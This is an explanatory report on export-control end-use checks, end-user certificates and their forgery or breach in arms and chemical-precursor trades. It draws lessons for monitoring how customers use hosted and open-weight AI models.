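# End-use checks in export control and what they offer for monitoring the use of AI models

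## What governments ask about the use of an export

Export control is the body of law by which a government decides which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, where they may go and who may have them. It covers weapons and many civilian products. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses such products, defines a dual-use item in its glossary, *Definitions of Terms*, as one with both commercial and military or proliferation applications. For example, a milling machine that cuts pump housings can also cut parts for a uranium centrifuge, and thiodiglycol, a solvent in some ballpoint inks, can be converted to mustard gas in a single reaction.

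Governments cannot tell from the product alone whether such a sale is harmless, so they ask the buyer what it is for. The item's final purpose is called its end use. The end user is the person or organization abroad that receives and ultimately uses the item. The US Commerce Department does not count freight forwarders or other intermediaries as end users.

Developers of AI models face a similar problem in finding out who uses a released model and for what, and in checking any use that customers might be required to declare. Export officials have tried for decades to establish how recipients in other countries use exports, through forms, signatures, visits and prosecutions. Their experience is the closest large record of how reliable such declarations and checks are.

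### Who runs the system

In the United States, three departments divide the work. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, licenses dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau's Commerce Control List has ten categories, including nuclear materials, electronics, computers and propulsion systems. Each category has separate entries for software and for technology, meaning the know-how to develop, make or use an item. The term "dual-use" is loose, since the regulations also cover purely commercial goods and some military items that were once on the State Department's list.

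The State Department, through its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, licenses commercial arms sales, in which a private company sells a foreign buyer something on the US Munitions List. Under the federal rule reprinted in CustomsMobile's *End-use monitoring*, the department must also monitor what happens to the arms, which it does through a program called Blue Lantern. The Defense Department handles government-to-government transfers, in which a foreign state buys weapons from the US government rather than the manufacturer, and monitors those weapons separately.

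Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy review license applications together on the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides dual-use cases by majority vote. The State Department chairs the subgroup that looks at exports of nuclear concern.

Supplier countries have formed four groups to keep their export controls roughly alike, because a buyer refused by one country can try another. Members of the Australia Group harmonize their controls on chemicals and biological agents that could be used in weapons, and on the equipment for making them. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. It followed COCOM, the Western bloc's Cold War committee, which its members disbanded in 1994. The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets conditions for exporting nuclear material, reactors and related dual-use equipment. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers rockets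 and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and their parts. Each member government writes the agreed items into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions, and none of the groups sends inspectors.

### One sale, from order to delivery

A hypothetical sale shows at which points governments ask about use. A company in Ohio makes a computer-controlled milling machine precise enough to be on the Commerce Control List. A trading company in Singapore orders one for a firm in Penang, Malaysia, that makes parts for irrigation pumps. A freight forwarder at the Malaysian port will receive the machine and truck it to the factory.

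The Ohio company must first work out whether it needs a license. According to the National Law Review, this usually depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the parties to the deal and the intended end use. The end use or end user can trigger the requirement even where the destination alone would not. Most exports need no license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts about 30,500 applications processed in calendar 2025, with an average wait of 62 days. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong alone in fiscal 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one license can cover several shipments.

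Suppose the milling machine does need a license. The exporter names every party on the application, each with a defined role. The Singapore trader is the purchaser. The forwarder at the port is an intermediate consignee, which takes possession only to get the goods delivered. The Penang firm is the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that receives the goods, and in this case it is also the end user. These roles often fall to different companies, but the exporter may not hide the ultimate consignee behind a middleman. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells applicants that a bank or forwarder cannot be the ultimate consignee, and it rejects post-office boxes as addresses.

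The same form has a box for the specific end use, which applicants must describe completely and in detail. The Bureau gives "research", "manufacturing" and "scientific uses" as examples of answers too vague to accept. "Milling cast-iron housings for irrigation pumps" would presumably be specific enough. The Bureau treats everything on the application as a continuing representation, so the exporter must report a material change in the facts while the license remains valid, even if the machine has already arrived.

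In some sales, Commerce also requires a signed statement from the buyer. The rule in eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* requires one when the application covers certain major defense equipment bound for any country except China, which has a separate end-user statement. A milling machine for Malaysia would not trigger that rule, but the Bureau may demand a statement case by case. Under the text reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser Content Requirements*, the buyer can certify that it will use the items as capital equipment in a manufacturing process, build them into a product, resell them in a named country or re-export them to one, or it can describe the use in its own words.

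The signer must be an official of the firm who knows the facts personally and has authority over what happens to the goods, and may not have an agent sign instead. The firm also promises not to re-export or resell the items to a country the license does not cover, or to anyone likely to misuse them, and to send a new statement if its intentions change. A false statement can lead to a fine, prison or exclusion from US trade. For a factory in Penang, losing American suppliers is probably the most immediate of these threats. The Bureau cannot tell from these requirements whether the statement is true when it is signed.

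An officer can find that out by visiting the end user. A visit before the Bureau approves the license, or before the goods ship, is called a pre-license check and is meant to establish that the end user is genuine. These visits are rare. Of the 1,840 end-use checks that the Bureau completed in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, only 54 came before shipment.

When the machine leaves Ohio, the exporter must put a notice on the commercial invoice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Destination control statement and other information furnished to consignees* gives the wording, which limits the goods to the named country and the named consignee or end user and forbids resale or transfer without US approval. According to the International Trade Administration, Commerce's trade promotion arm, arms exporters must include the same notice under the State Department's rules. Everyone who handles the paperwork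 is therefore warned, though a forwarder who ignores the notice may go unpunished.

The other 1,786 checks of fiscal 2025 were post-shipment verifications, which are visits after delivery. Officers made 174 of these for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General calculates that this was 0.0097 percent of exports there, or about one in ten thousand. That fraction understates coverage of the exports that matter, because the total includes ordinary goods that no one would think of inspecting and because Commerce specialists pick the cases by risk. Even so, the owner of a controlled machine in Shenzhen could reasonably expect never to be visited by an American inspector.

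### How goods leave the declared path

The milling machine could be diverted at several points, some of them before it ships. The Penang firm may be a front that has a real address and a real signature but intends from the start to pass the machine to someone the Bureau would have refused. Prosecutors in New York alleged a scheme of this kind in March 2026, when they charged three people with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia, which stand between the seller and the real buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the case in its annual report, which it published before any court had tested the allegations.

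Goods can also be diverted in transit. Shipping cargo through a third country on the way to its destination, called transshipment, is common and not an offense in itself, but it can let a dishonest forwarder store the goods and issue new shipping papers. After delivery, the owner may sell the machine to a buyer in another country. This is a re-export, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reexport* defines as sending an item from one foreign country to another; releasing controlled technology or source code abroad to a national of a third country also counts. A re-export can be legal if US rules permit it or the Bureau approves it.

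The machine may also never leave Malaysia. The Penang firm could sell it to a neighbor, or keep it and start cutting missile parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Transfer (in-country)* defines a change of end user or end use within a country as a transfer, and the original license covers neither change.

Diversion is the general term for these departures, in which an item passes to a user, place or purpose that the export authorization did not allow. Officials sometimes use the word more narrowly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes "unauthorized use" and diversion to an unintended user or location as separate findings, either of which can lead to an unfavorable rating. In this narrower sense, the night shift in Penang is unauthorized use but not diversion.

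### Who holds a thing, and what they do with it

The distinction that matters most for AI is between checking that a firm has a product and checking how the firm uses it. The Inspector General's office says the visiting officer verifies that goods are "accounted for and being used as intended". The second task is much harder than the first. To account for a firm's milling machine, the officer finds it and compares its serial number with the invoice, which may take an hour. To learn what the firm mills on it, the officer needs other evidence, such as workpieces, order books, the programs stored in the controller or a manager's explanation, and the firm has had time to prepare all of it. At best, this evidence shows how the firm uses the machine around the day of the visit. Finding the machine in place, with nothing odd around it, is good evidence that the firm has it but weak evidence of how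 the firm uses it.

The Commerce Department's rules on computing already distinguish misuse from diversion. Its Bureau of Industry and Security approves some companies abroad in advance as validated end users, so that exporters can ship to them without a license for each sale. In judging a candidate, officials must weigh its ability to guard against "both the misuse and diversion of computing resources". Misuse can occur without diversion, as when a customer on another continent runs a forbidden project on chips that never leave the declared hall. An inspector counting servers would not detect this. The reports that the Bureau requires from approved data centers focus more on hardware than on use. Twice a year the operator must list its controlled items and their arrival dates, and an operator approved for a single country must also list its current customers. The operator does not have to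 report what those customers compute. Part of these rules came in with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a Biden-era regulation that the Bureau now says it will not enforce and intends to rescind.

AI models change which questions about use are hardest to answer. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers and customers reach it over a network, so they never take possession of it. The provider can record every request, which shows it more of the use than an officer could see in a factory. But it may know much less about who the user is, and it can't see what the customer does with the answers. An open-weight model is more like the milling machine with its serial number removed. Anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, run it on private machines and pass on copies, and no one has a list of owners to visit.

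Existing export paperwork was written for physical goods and gives little help with either kind. The Commerce Department does not require a buyer's statement with license applications for software and technology, and the warning on the invoice applies only to goods shipped in tangible form.

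## End-user certificates and how they are forged or broken

In the arms trade, the buyer or its government signs an end-user certificate, a more formal version of the buyer's statement that the Commerce Department sometimes requires. The signer names the end user and promises not to pass the goods on without consent. A company usually has to submit the certificate before its government will license an export of rifles, rockets or ammunition. UN investigators and arms researchers have traced many diverted weapons to their certificates, so these are probably the best-documented broken declarations in export control.

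### What a certificate contains and who signs it

End-user certificates have no single standard form. In *End-User Certificates*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bromley and Griffiths (2010) compared the advice that the European Union, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe gave to licensing officers. All three told officers to require the names and addresses of the exporter and the end user, the country of final destination, a description of the goods with their quantity or value, the intended use, the date, and the signature and position of the person signing for the end user. Where appropriate, the buyer should also promise to use the goods only for the declared purpose. All three listed a ban on re-export, the names of any middlemen and a promise to confirm delivery as optional. Only Wassenaar's list had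 a clause letting the exporting state inspect the goods on site.

The Arms Trade Treaty has obliged its members since 2014 to take measures against diversion, and in 2018 they wrote their own voluntary guidance listing what an end-user certificate should contain. In *The Arms Trade Treaty*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and two partner organizations, Domit, Stohl and colleagues (2025) compared that list with those of six other bodies and found wide agreement on the essentials. The treaty members' list includes a register number and an expiry date, which make it harder for a dealer to show one certificate to several governments over several years.

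A buyer may promise never to re-export the arms, to re-export them only with written consent from the original exporting state, or to re-export them only as far as the certificate expressly allows.

When the buyer is a state, a senior government official is expected to sign the certificate. A private buyer, such as a gun dealer or a security company, signs its own statement, and its government should then stamp it to show that it knows of the import and approves, though not every government does so. Private buyers may also submit an import certificate, in which a government or a chamber of commerce vouches that they intend to import the goods. Countries have differed on whether a state buyer must sign anything. In *Arms exports end user certificates*, a 1987 exchange in the UK Parliament, the trade minister Alan Clark said that Britain required an end-user or import certificate only when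 the recipient was not a government body. He declined to disclose what checks officials made.

### Checking the paper and the delivery

A licensing officer who receives a certificate has to authenticate it, which means checking whether the named official signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. The officer also has to verify it, which means checking whether its contents are true and the stated end user is credible, because an authentic certificate can still contain false statements.

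To authenticate a certificate, the officer can examine the paper and compare the signature and seal with specimens, if the two governments have exchanged any. The OSCE's handbook recommends printing certificates on banknote paper, which a forger cannot easily buy. A safer method is to ask the issuing ministry to confirm the certificate through a channel the dealer does not control, such as the exporting country's embassy. Brazil has reported that, in risky cases, it checks certificates by contacting the importing government directly.

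Sweden went further when Bromley and Griffiths wrote, supplying its own certificates on banknote paper. The Swedish exporter had to ensure that the foreign customer completed one, and a signed copy then reached the licensing authority through the Swedish embassy in the importing country. A good printer would be little help to a dealer trying to forge one of these certificates, since he would need a blank Swedish form and a way to get it past the embassy.

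All of this happens before shipment. A delivery verification certificate, which the importing country's authorities issue afterwards, confirms that the goods reached the end user. Albania, Canada and France are among the states that have told the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat they request such confirmation, in some cases only for risky transfers.

It is most useful against shipments that never arrive, as a Bosnian case shows. In early 2005 a dealer's application to export surplus arms from Bosnia included a Swiss import certificate for 30,000 Kalashnikov-type rifles, 59 million rounds of ammunition and several thousand machine guns. Switzerland received 4,272 of the rifles and perhaps some of the machine guns. According to the EU's military mission in Bosnia, almost 12,000 rifles and more than 24 million rifle rounds went to Iraqi government forces on the basis of Swiss import certificates.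 The Swiss broker said someone else had used the papers without his knowledge.

Authenticating the certificate would not have revealed a problem, because Swiss officials had issued it. Swiss rules required the importer to prove that the goods had arrived or return the unused certificate, but the broker did not cancel the import license until August 2005, after the legal deadline and the last shipment to Iraq. If the Bosnian authorities had required Swiss confirmation of each delivery before releasing the next, they would probably have noticed the problem much sooner.

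### Forged certificates

Between June and August 2002, six air shipments carried more than 200 tons of rifles, grenades, mines, missile launchers and ammunition from Yugoslavia to Liberia, which was under a UN arms embargo. The export papers listed Nigeria as the destination. According to UN News (2002), a dealer in Belgrade had supplied the arms, and the UN experts investigating the case obtained the false end-user certificates used for the sale. Temex, the Yugoslav company that sold the weapons, claimed it considered the deals legal, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Says Liberia Illegally Importing Arms*.

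The smugglers also needed permission to fly to Liberia, so they filed a second set of papers for the same aircraft that described the cargo as drilling equipment for a diamond mine. Officials in a different country saw the first set, which listed arms for Nigeria. A single inquiry to the Nigerian defense ministry would probably have stopped the first shipment.

Forgers could also work in bulk. Human Rights Watch's *No Questions Asked* (2001), a briefing on an earlier UN investigation of Liberia, describes how Pecos, a front company in Guinea, supplied false Guinean certificates to the network of the arms broker Victor Bout. Dealers used them in several countries. Human Rights Watch blamed the forgers no more than the governments that sold the arms, whose officials "almost never checked" the documents. A licensing officer should be able to catch some forgeries without the help of banknote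 paper. Domit and colleagues reproduce one, first published by a UN panel on Somalia, that bears the name of a state that no longer exists.

Other forgeries are much better. On 13 June 2005 the security ministry of Burkina Faso issued a genuine certificate with the reference number 0123/SECU/CAB. Someone then forged another with the same date and number and what looked like the minister's signature. The forged certificate covered 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets for RPG-7 launchers. UN experts monitoring the embargo on Côte d'Ivoire obtained it in July 2006 and concluded that it was false and that nobody could identify the real end user. The government of Burkina Faso later confirmed the forgery. The director of the broker named on it was a retired Ukrainian air force officer whose identity had apparently been stolen.

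If a licensing officer had telephoned the ministry to ask whether certificate 0123/SECU/CAB existed, the ministry would truthfully have said yes. To expose this forgery, the officer would have had to send the whole document for the ministry to compare with its own copy. Authentication can therefore expose a good forgery only if it covers the contents as well as the number and the signature.

### Genuine certificates signed in bad faith

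Authentication fails when the government that signed the certificate is part of the scheme. In a clear early case, a certificate dated 10 February 1999 authorized a Gibraltar company to buy weapons for the sole use of Burkina Faso's defense ministry. Lieutenant-Colonel Gilbert Diendéré, head of the country's Presidential Guard, signed it. Ukraine licensed the sale, and on 13 March its state arms exporter delivered 68 tons of weapons, including anti-tank weapons and surface-to-air missiles, to Burkina Faso's capital, Ouagadougou.

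The first onward flight to Liberia left three days later. The aircraft was a VIP jet with so little room for cargo that it had to make repeated trips until the end of the month. The United Nations (2000) panel of experts on Sierra Leone, which reconstructed these flights, found that Liberia's government was arming the Revolutionary United Front, a Sierra Leonean rebel movement under embargo. Burkina Faso's authorities denied any re-export and showed a panel member weapons that they said came from the shipment.

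A delivery verification certificate would not have helped, because one issued by Burkina Faso on 13 March would have been accurate that day but misleading by 16 March.

McMahon (2001), reporting on the Security Council's debate for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, noted that the panel accepted that Ukraine had received legitimate certificates but faulted it for a lack of restraint and diligence. The head of a presidential guard had signed on behalf of a defense ministry. Burkina Faso's president was a close ally of Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, and more than 400 of Burkina Faso's soldiers had been in Liberia during Taylor's rebellion a few years earlier. An officer who weighed these facts alongside the signature and asked where the weapons were likely to go might have refused the license.

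Ukraine appears to have been more careful the next time, but its checks did not prevent diversion. In July 2000 it approved the export of 113 tons of ammunition, about five million cartridges, to Côte d'Ivoire, on a certificate signed by General Robert Gueï, then the head of state. Ukraine told UN investigators that it had taken steps to authenticate the document and had sent a representative to accompany the flight. Most of the cartridges were still moved to another plane and flown to Liberia, under an arrangement to which Gueï was a party, according to Human Rights Watch's summary of the investigation. Ukraine had an interest in describing its own checks generously. But even if officials in Kyiv did everything they claimed, they could not have obtained a more authoritative signature than the head of state's.

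Better paperwork would help a little against this kind of fraud. If importing governments had told exporters which officials may sign, exporters might have questioned a certificate from the Presidential Guard. But such a list would not stop a certificate signed by a general who is also head of state, because he would be on it.

### Promises broken after delivery

A buyer can also sign a certificate in good faith and later break it. In 2003 Switzerland exported more than 225,000 hand grenades to a Middle Eastern country that had signed a declaration not to re-export them. The following year the buyer gave some of them to another country in the region for counter-terrorism operations, and the recipient lost control of them. In 2012 Swiss media reported grenades of this model in Syria. In 2021 investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that traces weapons found in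 war zones, documented one in Aleppo province.

The Swiss authorities considered the gift a diversion, but this was open to dispute because their form did not define re-export or distinguish it from a donation or a loan. In 2012 they adopted wording that also rules out unpaid transfers, and in 2013 they began systematic visits to check delivered arms. The new wording makes a breach easier to prove but does not help detect one, which is presumably why the Swiss added the visits.

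On 18 February 2016, Conflict Armament Research documented the launch tube of an anti-tank missile in Amadi, Iraq, in territory where Islamic State had been fighting. A Bulgarian factory had made it, and Bulgaria had exported it to the United States on 12 December 2015, 68 days earlier. The Bulgarian authorities confirmed that the license application had included an end-user certificate naming the United States. From this and other traces between 2014 and 2017, the organization concluded that the United States and Saudi Arabia had passed on imported weapons, apparently to Syrian opposition forces, without the original exporters' consent. Islamic State then captured or otherwise obtained some of them.

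The 68-day interval leaves little time for a change of plan. If American officials already intended to send the missile to Syria when they signed the certificate, the case resembles Côte d'Ivoire's more than Switzerland's. Tracing a serial number shows where a weapon went but not what the signer intended. That intent hardly matters to the Bulgarian licensing officer, because the certificate was genuine either way and came from a NATO ally.

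In a case involving much larger equipment, Czechia sold the United Arab Emirates seven Mi-24V attack helicopters in 2015 under a license that barred retransfer. UN experts on Libya later obtained a contract from early 2017 for the Libyan National Army, a faction in that country's civil war, to buy eleven such helicopters. Seven of the serial numbers matched the Czech ones. In a related case, the experts had stronger evidence than a contract. Belarus had delivered four Mi-24Ps to the Emirates in 2014, and observers saw one of them at an air base in eastern Libya in 2015. Belarus told the experts that nobody had asked for its permission.

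The paperwork helped investigators after the items had been diverted. Because the exporting governments had kept licenses and serial numbers, investigators could show who had received each item and what the recipient had promised. Without those records, they would have known only that a missile tube found in Ramadi was made in Bulgaria.

Weapons can be lost to an armed group even when the buyer breaks no promise. According to GRIP (2019), a Brussels research institute, Bulgaria legally sold machine guns and rockets to Iraq between 2005 and 2011, and Islamic State took most of them when it captured Mosul in June 2014. No one had lied to Bulgaria, and no end-user certificate could have prevented the seizure.

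### What licensing officers accept

Some governments do not apply the standards that already exist. In 2019 Conflict Armament Research analyzed 75 end-user documents from its archive, which 15 countries had supplied in response to its tracing requests. Only 35 clearly named the exporting company, and 14 gave its full address. Nearly half of the certificates lacked a unique reference number. Two documents issued by the same authority five years apart carried the same number. Domit and colleagues think poor record-keeping is a more likely explanation than fraud. Almost all 75 documents contained a promise not to re-export, worded in 19 different ways.

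Every document in the sample was connected to arms that were later diverted, and there is no matching sample from transfers that went well. The analysis therefore can't establish that bad certificates cause diversion, since honest buyers may fill in forms just as badly. The re-export clause is more informative, because it was present in nearly every case and the arms were diverted anyway, although some may have been stolen or captured rather than re-exported.

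Bromley and Griffiths give three examples of certificates an officer might have to assess. One, allegedly issued by the security ministry of Equatorial Guinea in 2005, did not identify the exporter, so many dealers in different countries could have used it. One from Chad had no government seal or certificate number. A third, allegedly from Tanzania, was nearly complete, but the broker who submitted it was not the one named on it. The exporting country's law did not forbid this.

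The Small Arms Survey (2008), a research project in Geneva, found that the ten leading exporters of small arms made too little use of delivery verification and largely neglected to monitor end use. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty also file reports on their own control systems, and Domit and colleagues read the 70 that were public in May 2025. At least 61 of the governments reported using end-user documentation. Eighteen that export arms explicitly reported keeping records of it, which lets them check a new application against a buyer's past conduct. The reports are governments' own descriptions of their procedures, so they cannot show how often officials verify the documents.

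### Proposals for a common certificate

Investigators repeatedly recommended a standard certificate. In 2001 the UN panel on Liberia asked for a working group to develop one that would be hard to forge, and Human Rights Watch's *Liberia UN Arms Embargo Failing* (2001) urged the Security Council to set up the group immediately. After the Yugoslav shipments of 2002, the experts asked for such a group again, as RFE/RL (2002) reported. In 2008 the UN Secretary-General called for an international framework to standardize and authenticate certificates. His best argument was that customs officers in transit countries have to judge certificates from governments they seldom deal with, and have no agreed format to compare them with.

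Brazil, Liechtenstein, Mexico and Peru supported him. The United States objected that illicit brokers could produce forgeries anyway, and that countries needed robust monitoring, with inspections before and after shipment. The objection is too strong where certificates are forged. A standard form would not stop a skilled forger by itself, but a shared list of signatories and a direct line to the issuing ministry would have stopped most of the forgeries described above. The objection does hold for Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire and the Swiss grenades, where the documents were genuine.

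Governments have since adopted parts of the proposal, mostly region by region. The OSCE's members agreed in 2008 to exchange samples of their national certificates, and 47 of the 56 had done so by September 2009. In 2021 the European Union set common elements for certificates covering small arms, light weapons and their ammunition. In April 2025 it added a rule that member states may grant arms export licenses only on "reliable prior knowledge of end use" in the destination country. This will generally require a thoroughly checked certificate or some official authorization. Member states may also require end users to agree to verification after delivery.

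The worldwide version has made less progress. UNIDIR's *A Menu of Options to Enhance the Common Understanding of End Use/r* (2023) identifies differences between national systems as a factor in diversion. In 2025 Domit and colleagues were still proposing a voluntary common template for members of the Arms Trade Treaty and a secure platform for sharing the names of officials authorized to sign certificates. Bromley and Griffiths had pointed out that exporting states need not wait for a treaty, because importing governments would have to issue better certificates if licensing officers refused incomplete ones.

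Whether officers will refuse depends partly on whether the certificate shields them from blame. Human Rights Watch observed that several eastern European governments whose weapons had reached embargoed forces said they had exported them legally and could not be responsible for what happened next. A certificate on file supported that answer, even if no one had checked it. An AI company that asks customers to declare their intended use could easily end up with a similar signed statement, which protects the company but gives it very little information. Checking customers' identities would address the equivalent of forgery, but it would not catch a real customer who lies about the purpose or later changes it.

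## Chemical precursors and the declarations that came with them

A precursor is a chemical used to make another chemical. Most precursors of chemical weapons have legitimate uses on a much larger scale, so their buyers often have less to hide than arms smugglers, who must conceal either the cargo or its destination. For example, textile dyers and ink makers buy thiodiglycol, which Iraq used in the 1980s to make mustard agent, a weapon that blisters the skin and lungs. "Ink production" is a believable answer on a form, and the chemical is the same whether or not the answer is true.

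Chemicals are also harder to follow after delivery than rifles or machine tools. They have no serial numbers, a trader can pour them from one drum into another, and an honest buyer uses them up. An officer who visits an ink factory a year after a delivery would probably find the thiodiglycol gone whether the owner had made ink with it or sold it on. To tell which, the officer would have to compare the factory's purchases with its ink sales, using records the factory itself keeps. Even a firm that really makes ink could order twice the thiodiglycol it needs and sell the rest.

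The more common an ingredient is, the less a purchase reveals about the buyer's purpose. The nerve agent sarin, for example, is made with isopropanol, the rubbing alcohol found in disinfectants and paint varnish. Governments could not realistically license every sale of isopropanol, so control lists cover more specialized precursors, and weapons programs can still buy the ordinary ones.

### Iraq's pesticide enterprise

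In the early 1980s Iraq ran its chemical weapons program under the name State Establishment for Pesticide Production. The name was a good cover because some pesticides are chemically close to nerve agents, and a pesticide maker has reason to order similar ingredients and equipment. In 1983 the enterprise bought about 500 tons of thiodiglycol from a Belgian plant of the American company Phillips Petroleum, through a Dutch trading firm. Neither Belgium nor the Netherlands then required a license for thiodiglycol, so Iraq did not have to make an official declaration of its use. The buyer's name was the only indication of use that anyone had, and nobody was obliged to check it.

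In early 1984, US customs officers at Kennedy airport in New York held a shipment of potassium fluoride, an ingredient of nerve agents, that an Iraqi pesticide enterprise had ordered. The seller had broken no law. That March, UN experts confirmed the use of mustard agent and the nerve agent tabun against Iranian troops in the Iran-Iraq war. The United States then began requiring licenses to export thiodiglycol and a few other precursors to either country.

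### The Australia Group

Other Western governments introduced their own controls around the same time. Their lists differed, so Iraq could buy in one country what another had stopped selling. Australia proposed that the supplier countries share information, and in June 1985 officials from 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels. The Australia Group, which grew out of that meeting, now has more than 40 members.

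The Australia Group relies on guidelines and common control lists that its members agree on, rather than a treaty. *Australia Group (AG)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research organization, reports that all members license more than 60 precursors, along with manufacturing equipment, related technology and disease agents. The group requires new members to have working licensing and enforcement systems, with legal penalties for violations. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, describes the group's lists and guidelines as de facto international standards.

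The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* tell a licensing officer what to weigh before approving a sale, including the buyer's declared end use and the role of any middlemen. The current version (2015) covers know-how sent electronically as well as physical goods. Before approving the sale of a listed item, a member must conclude that the buyer does not intend to re-export it, conclude that the buyer's government would control a re-export under similar rules, or obtain an assurance that nobody will pass the item to a third country without the member's consent. This assurance is the end-use undertaking, which works much like the promise on an arms certificate.

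Members also tell each other when they refuse a license. Since 2002, a member that wants to approve essentially the same sale, meaning the same chemical to the same consignee, must first consult the member that refused. Officials call this the no-undercut rule. It deals with the kind of shopping around that Iraq had done, and it lets licensing officials in one country learn of another's suspicions.

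The rule has gaps. The second government may still approve the sale after consulting. A refused buyer who sets up a new company counts as a new consignee, so the earlier refusal will not match unless an officer connects the new company to the buyer. Members send notices only of refusals, so the others get no warning if the first country approves a bad sale.

Chemical producers outside the group have long complained that it discriminates against them, and Brockmann reports renewed criticism. Members replied in a statement from their 2002 meeting, reprinted by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organization. They said that licensing, when applied fairly, lets legitimate trade grow without fear that it is feeding weapons programs.

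### Alcolac and van Anraat

Once exporting thiodiglycol to Iraq required a license, buyers there had a reason to lie about the destination. In 1987 and 1988 Alcolac International, a chemical company in Baltimore, sold thiodiglycol to two groups of middlemen who supplied opposite sides of the Iran-Iraq War. One group sent more than 500 tons to Iraq through Europe and the Jordanian port of Aqaba. The other, run by a German trader, sent smaller amounts to Iran on papers that named other Asian destinations.

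The exporters had declared false destinations, and it seems no one checked those destinations before the first drums left. US customs agents uncovered the trade through a criminal investigation. In 1988 they emptied the drums in one consignment for Iran, refilled them with water and let the shipment continue. Alcolac pleaded guilty to an export offense in 1989.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, bought thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan from 1984 to 1988 and sold it to Iraq through several companies, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, a summary of the appeal judgment. JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) puts the total at 1,100 tons. Iraq turned the chemical into mustard agent, which it used against Iranians and its own Kurdish population.

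Italian police arrested van Anraat in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he was released and fled to Iraq, where he lived until the invasion of 2003. He then returned to the Netherlands, where prosecutors charged him with complicity in genocide and in war crimes. These are far graver offenses than a false entry on a shipping paper, and they require proof of what the seller knew. Van Anraat claimed he thought the thiodiglycol was for the textile industry.

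In 2005 the trial court sentenced Van Anraat to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because, according to the International Crimes Database's summary of the ruling, prosecutors had not proved he knew at the time that Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurds. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and the Supreme Court cut it to 16 and a half, according to DutchNews' *High court confirms Iraq chemicals sentence* (2009). In *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands*, the European Court of Human Rights later quoted the appeal court's conclusion that he had "played an important part" in Iraq's production by supplying the precursor. *Decision that Van Anraat must pay compensation to victims of chemical attacks*, a notice from the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, reports that the appeal court in The Hague upheld a 2013 judgment requiring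 him to compensate victims.

The first conviction came 17 years after his last delivery. Investigators could reconstruct the trade from the supplier's invoices and the shipping lines' bills of lading, but these records did not prevent the mustard attacks.

### The certificate in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons and regulates trade in their ingredients. It lists the chemicals it covers in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains the warfare agents themselves and a few close precursors with almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 chemicals, including thiodiglycol, have moderate commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The treaty's secretariat, in The Hague, is part of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

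Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside the treaty. In a paper for a United Nations conference, the OPCW described monitoring declared trade as an essential part of preventing the return of chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) lists four states outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. It records no reported transfer of Schedule 2 chemicals to any of them in 2017, based on information from the exporting states.

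Members may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to those four states if the recipient's government supplies an end-use certificate. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in Acts Online's South African reprint, the government must certify that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred again. It must also state their types and quantities, their end uses, and the end users' names and addresses.

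The US Bureau of Industry and Security forbids any American to export a Schedule 3 chemical to a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention without an end-use certificate, and the exporter may also need a license. The UK government's *End user certificate for Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 3 chemicals* has one section for the end user to sign and another for an authorized official of the recipient state, who must add a ministry stamp. The British authorities do not accept digital signatures. If the buyer will turn the chemical into something else, the form must also describe that product and its use.

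This system covers very little trade. For 2023, seven members declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members (OPCW, 2025). The system's main weakness is that the government that stamps the form may be the one that wants the weapon, the same problem UN investigators found in Burkina Faso's arms certificates. The stamp is more useful against a private buyer whose own government would disapprove.

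The treaty requires no such certificate for transfers between members. The drafters relied instead on each member's promise never to make chemical weapons, on its declarations and on inspections of its chemical plants. Syria joined in October 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. After that, a European company could have sold it a Schedule 3 chemical without a treaty certificate, though the company would still have had to comply with European sanctions.

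### Exports to Syria with and without licenses

Syria had bought much of what it needed decades earlier. In July 2014 William Hague, then the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that British companies had sold Syria several hundred tons of dimethyl phosphite in 1983 and a similar amount in 1985. In 1986 they sold it several hundred tons of trimethyl phosphite and a smaller quantity of hydrogen fluoride, which went through a third country. All three chemicals have civilian uses, such as in plastics and pharmaceuticals. Hague thought it likely that Syria had used them in its nerve agent program.

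Britain was only starting to control precursors when these sales took place, so the companies did not need to misrepresent anything. The sales came to light some 30 years later, when British officials went back through their files after Syria had joined the treaty and had to account for its program.

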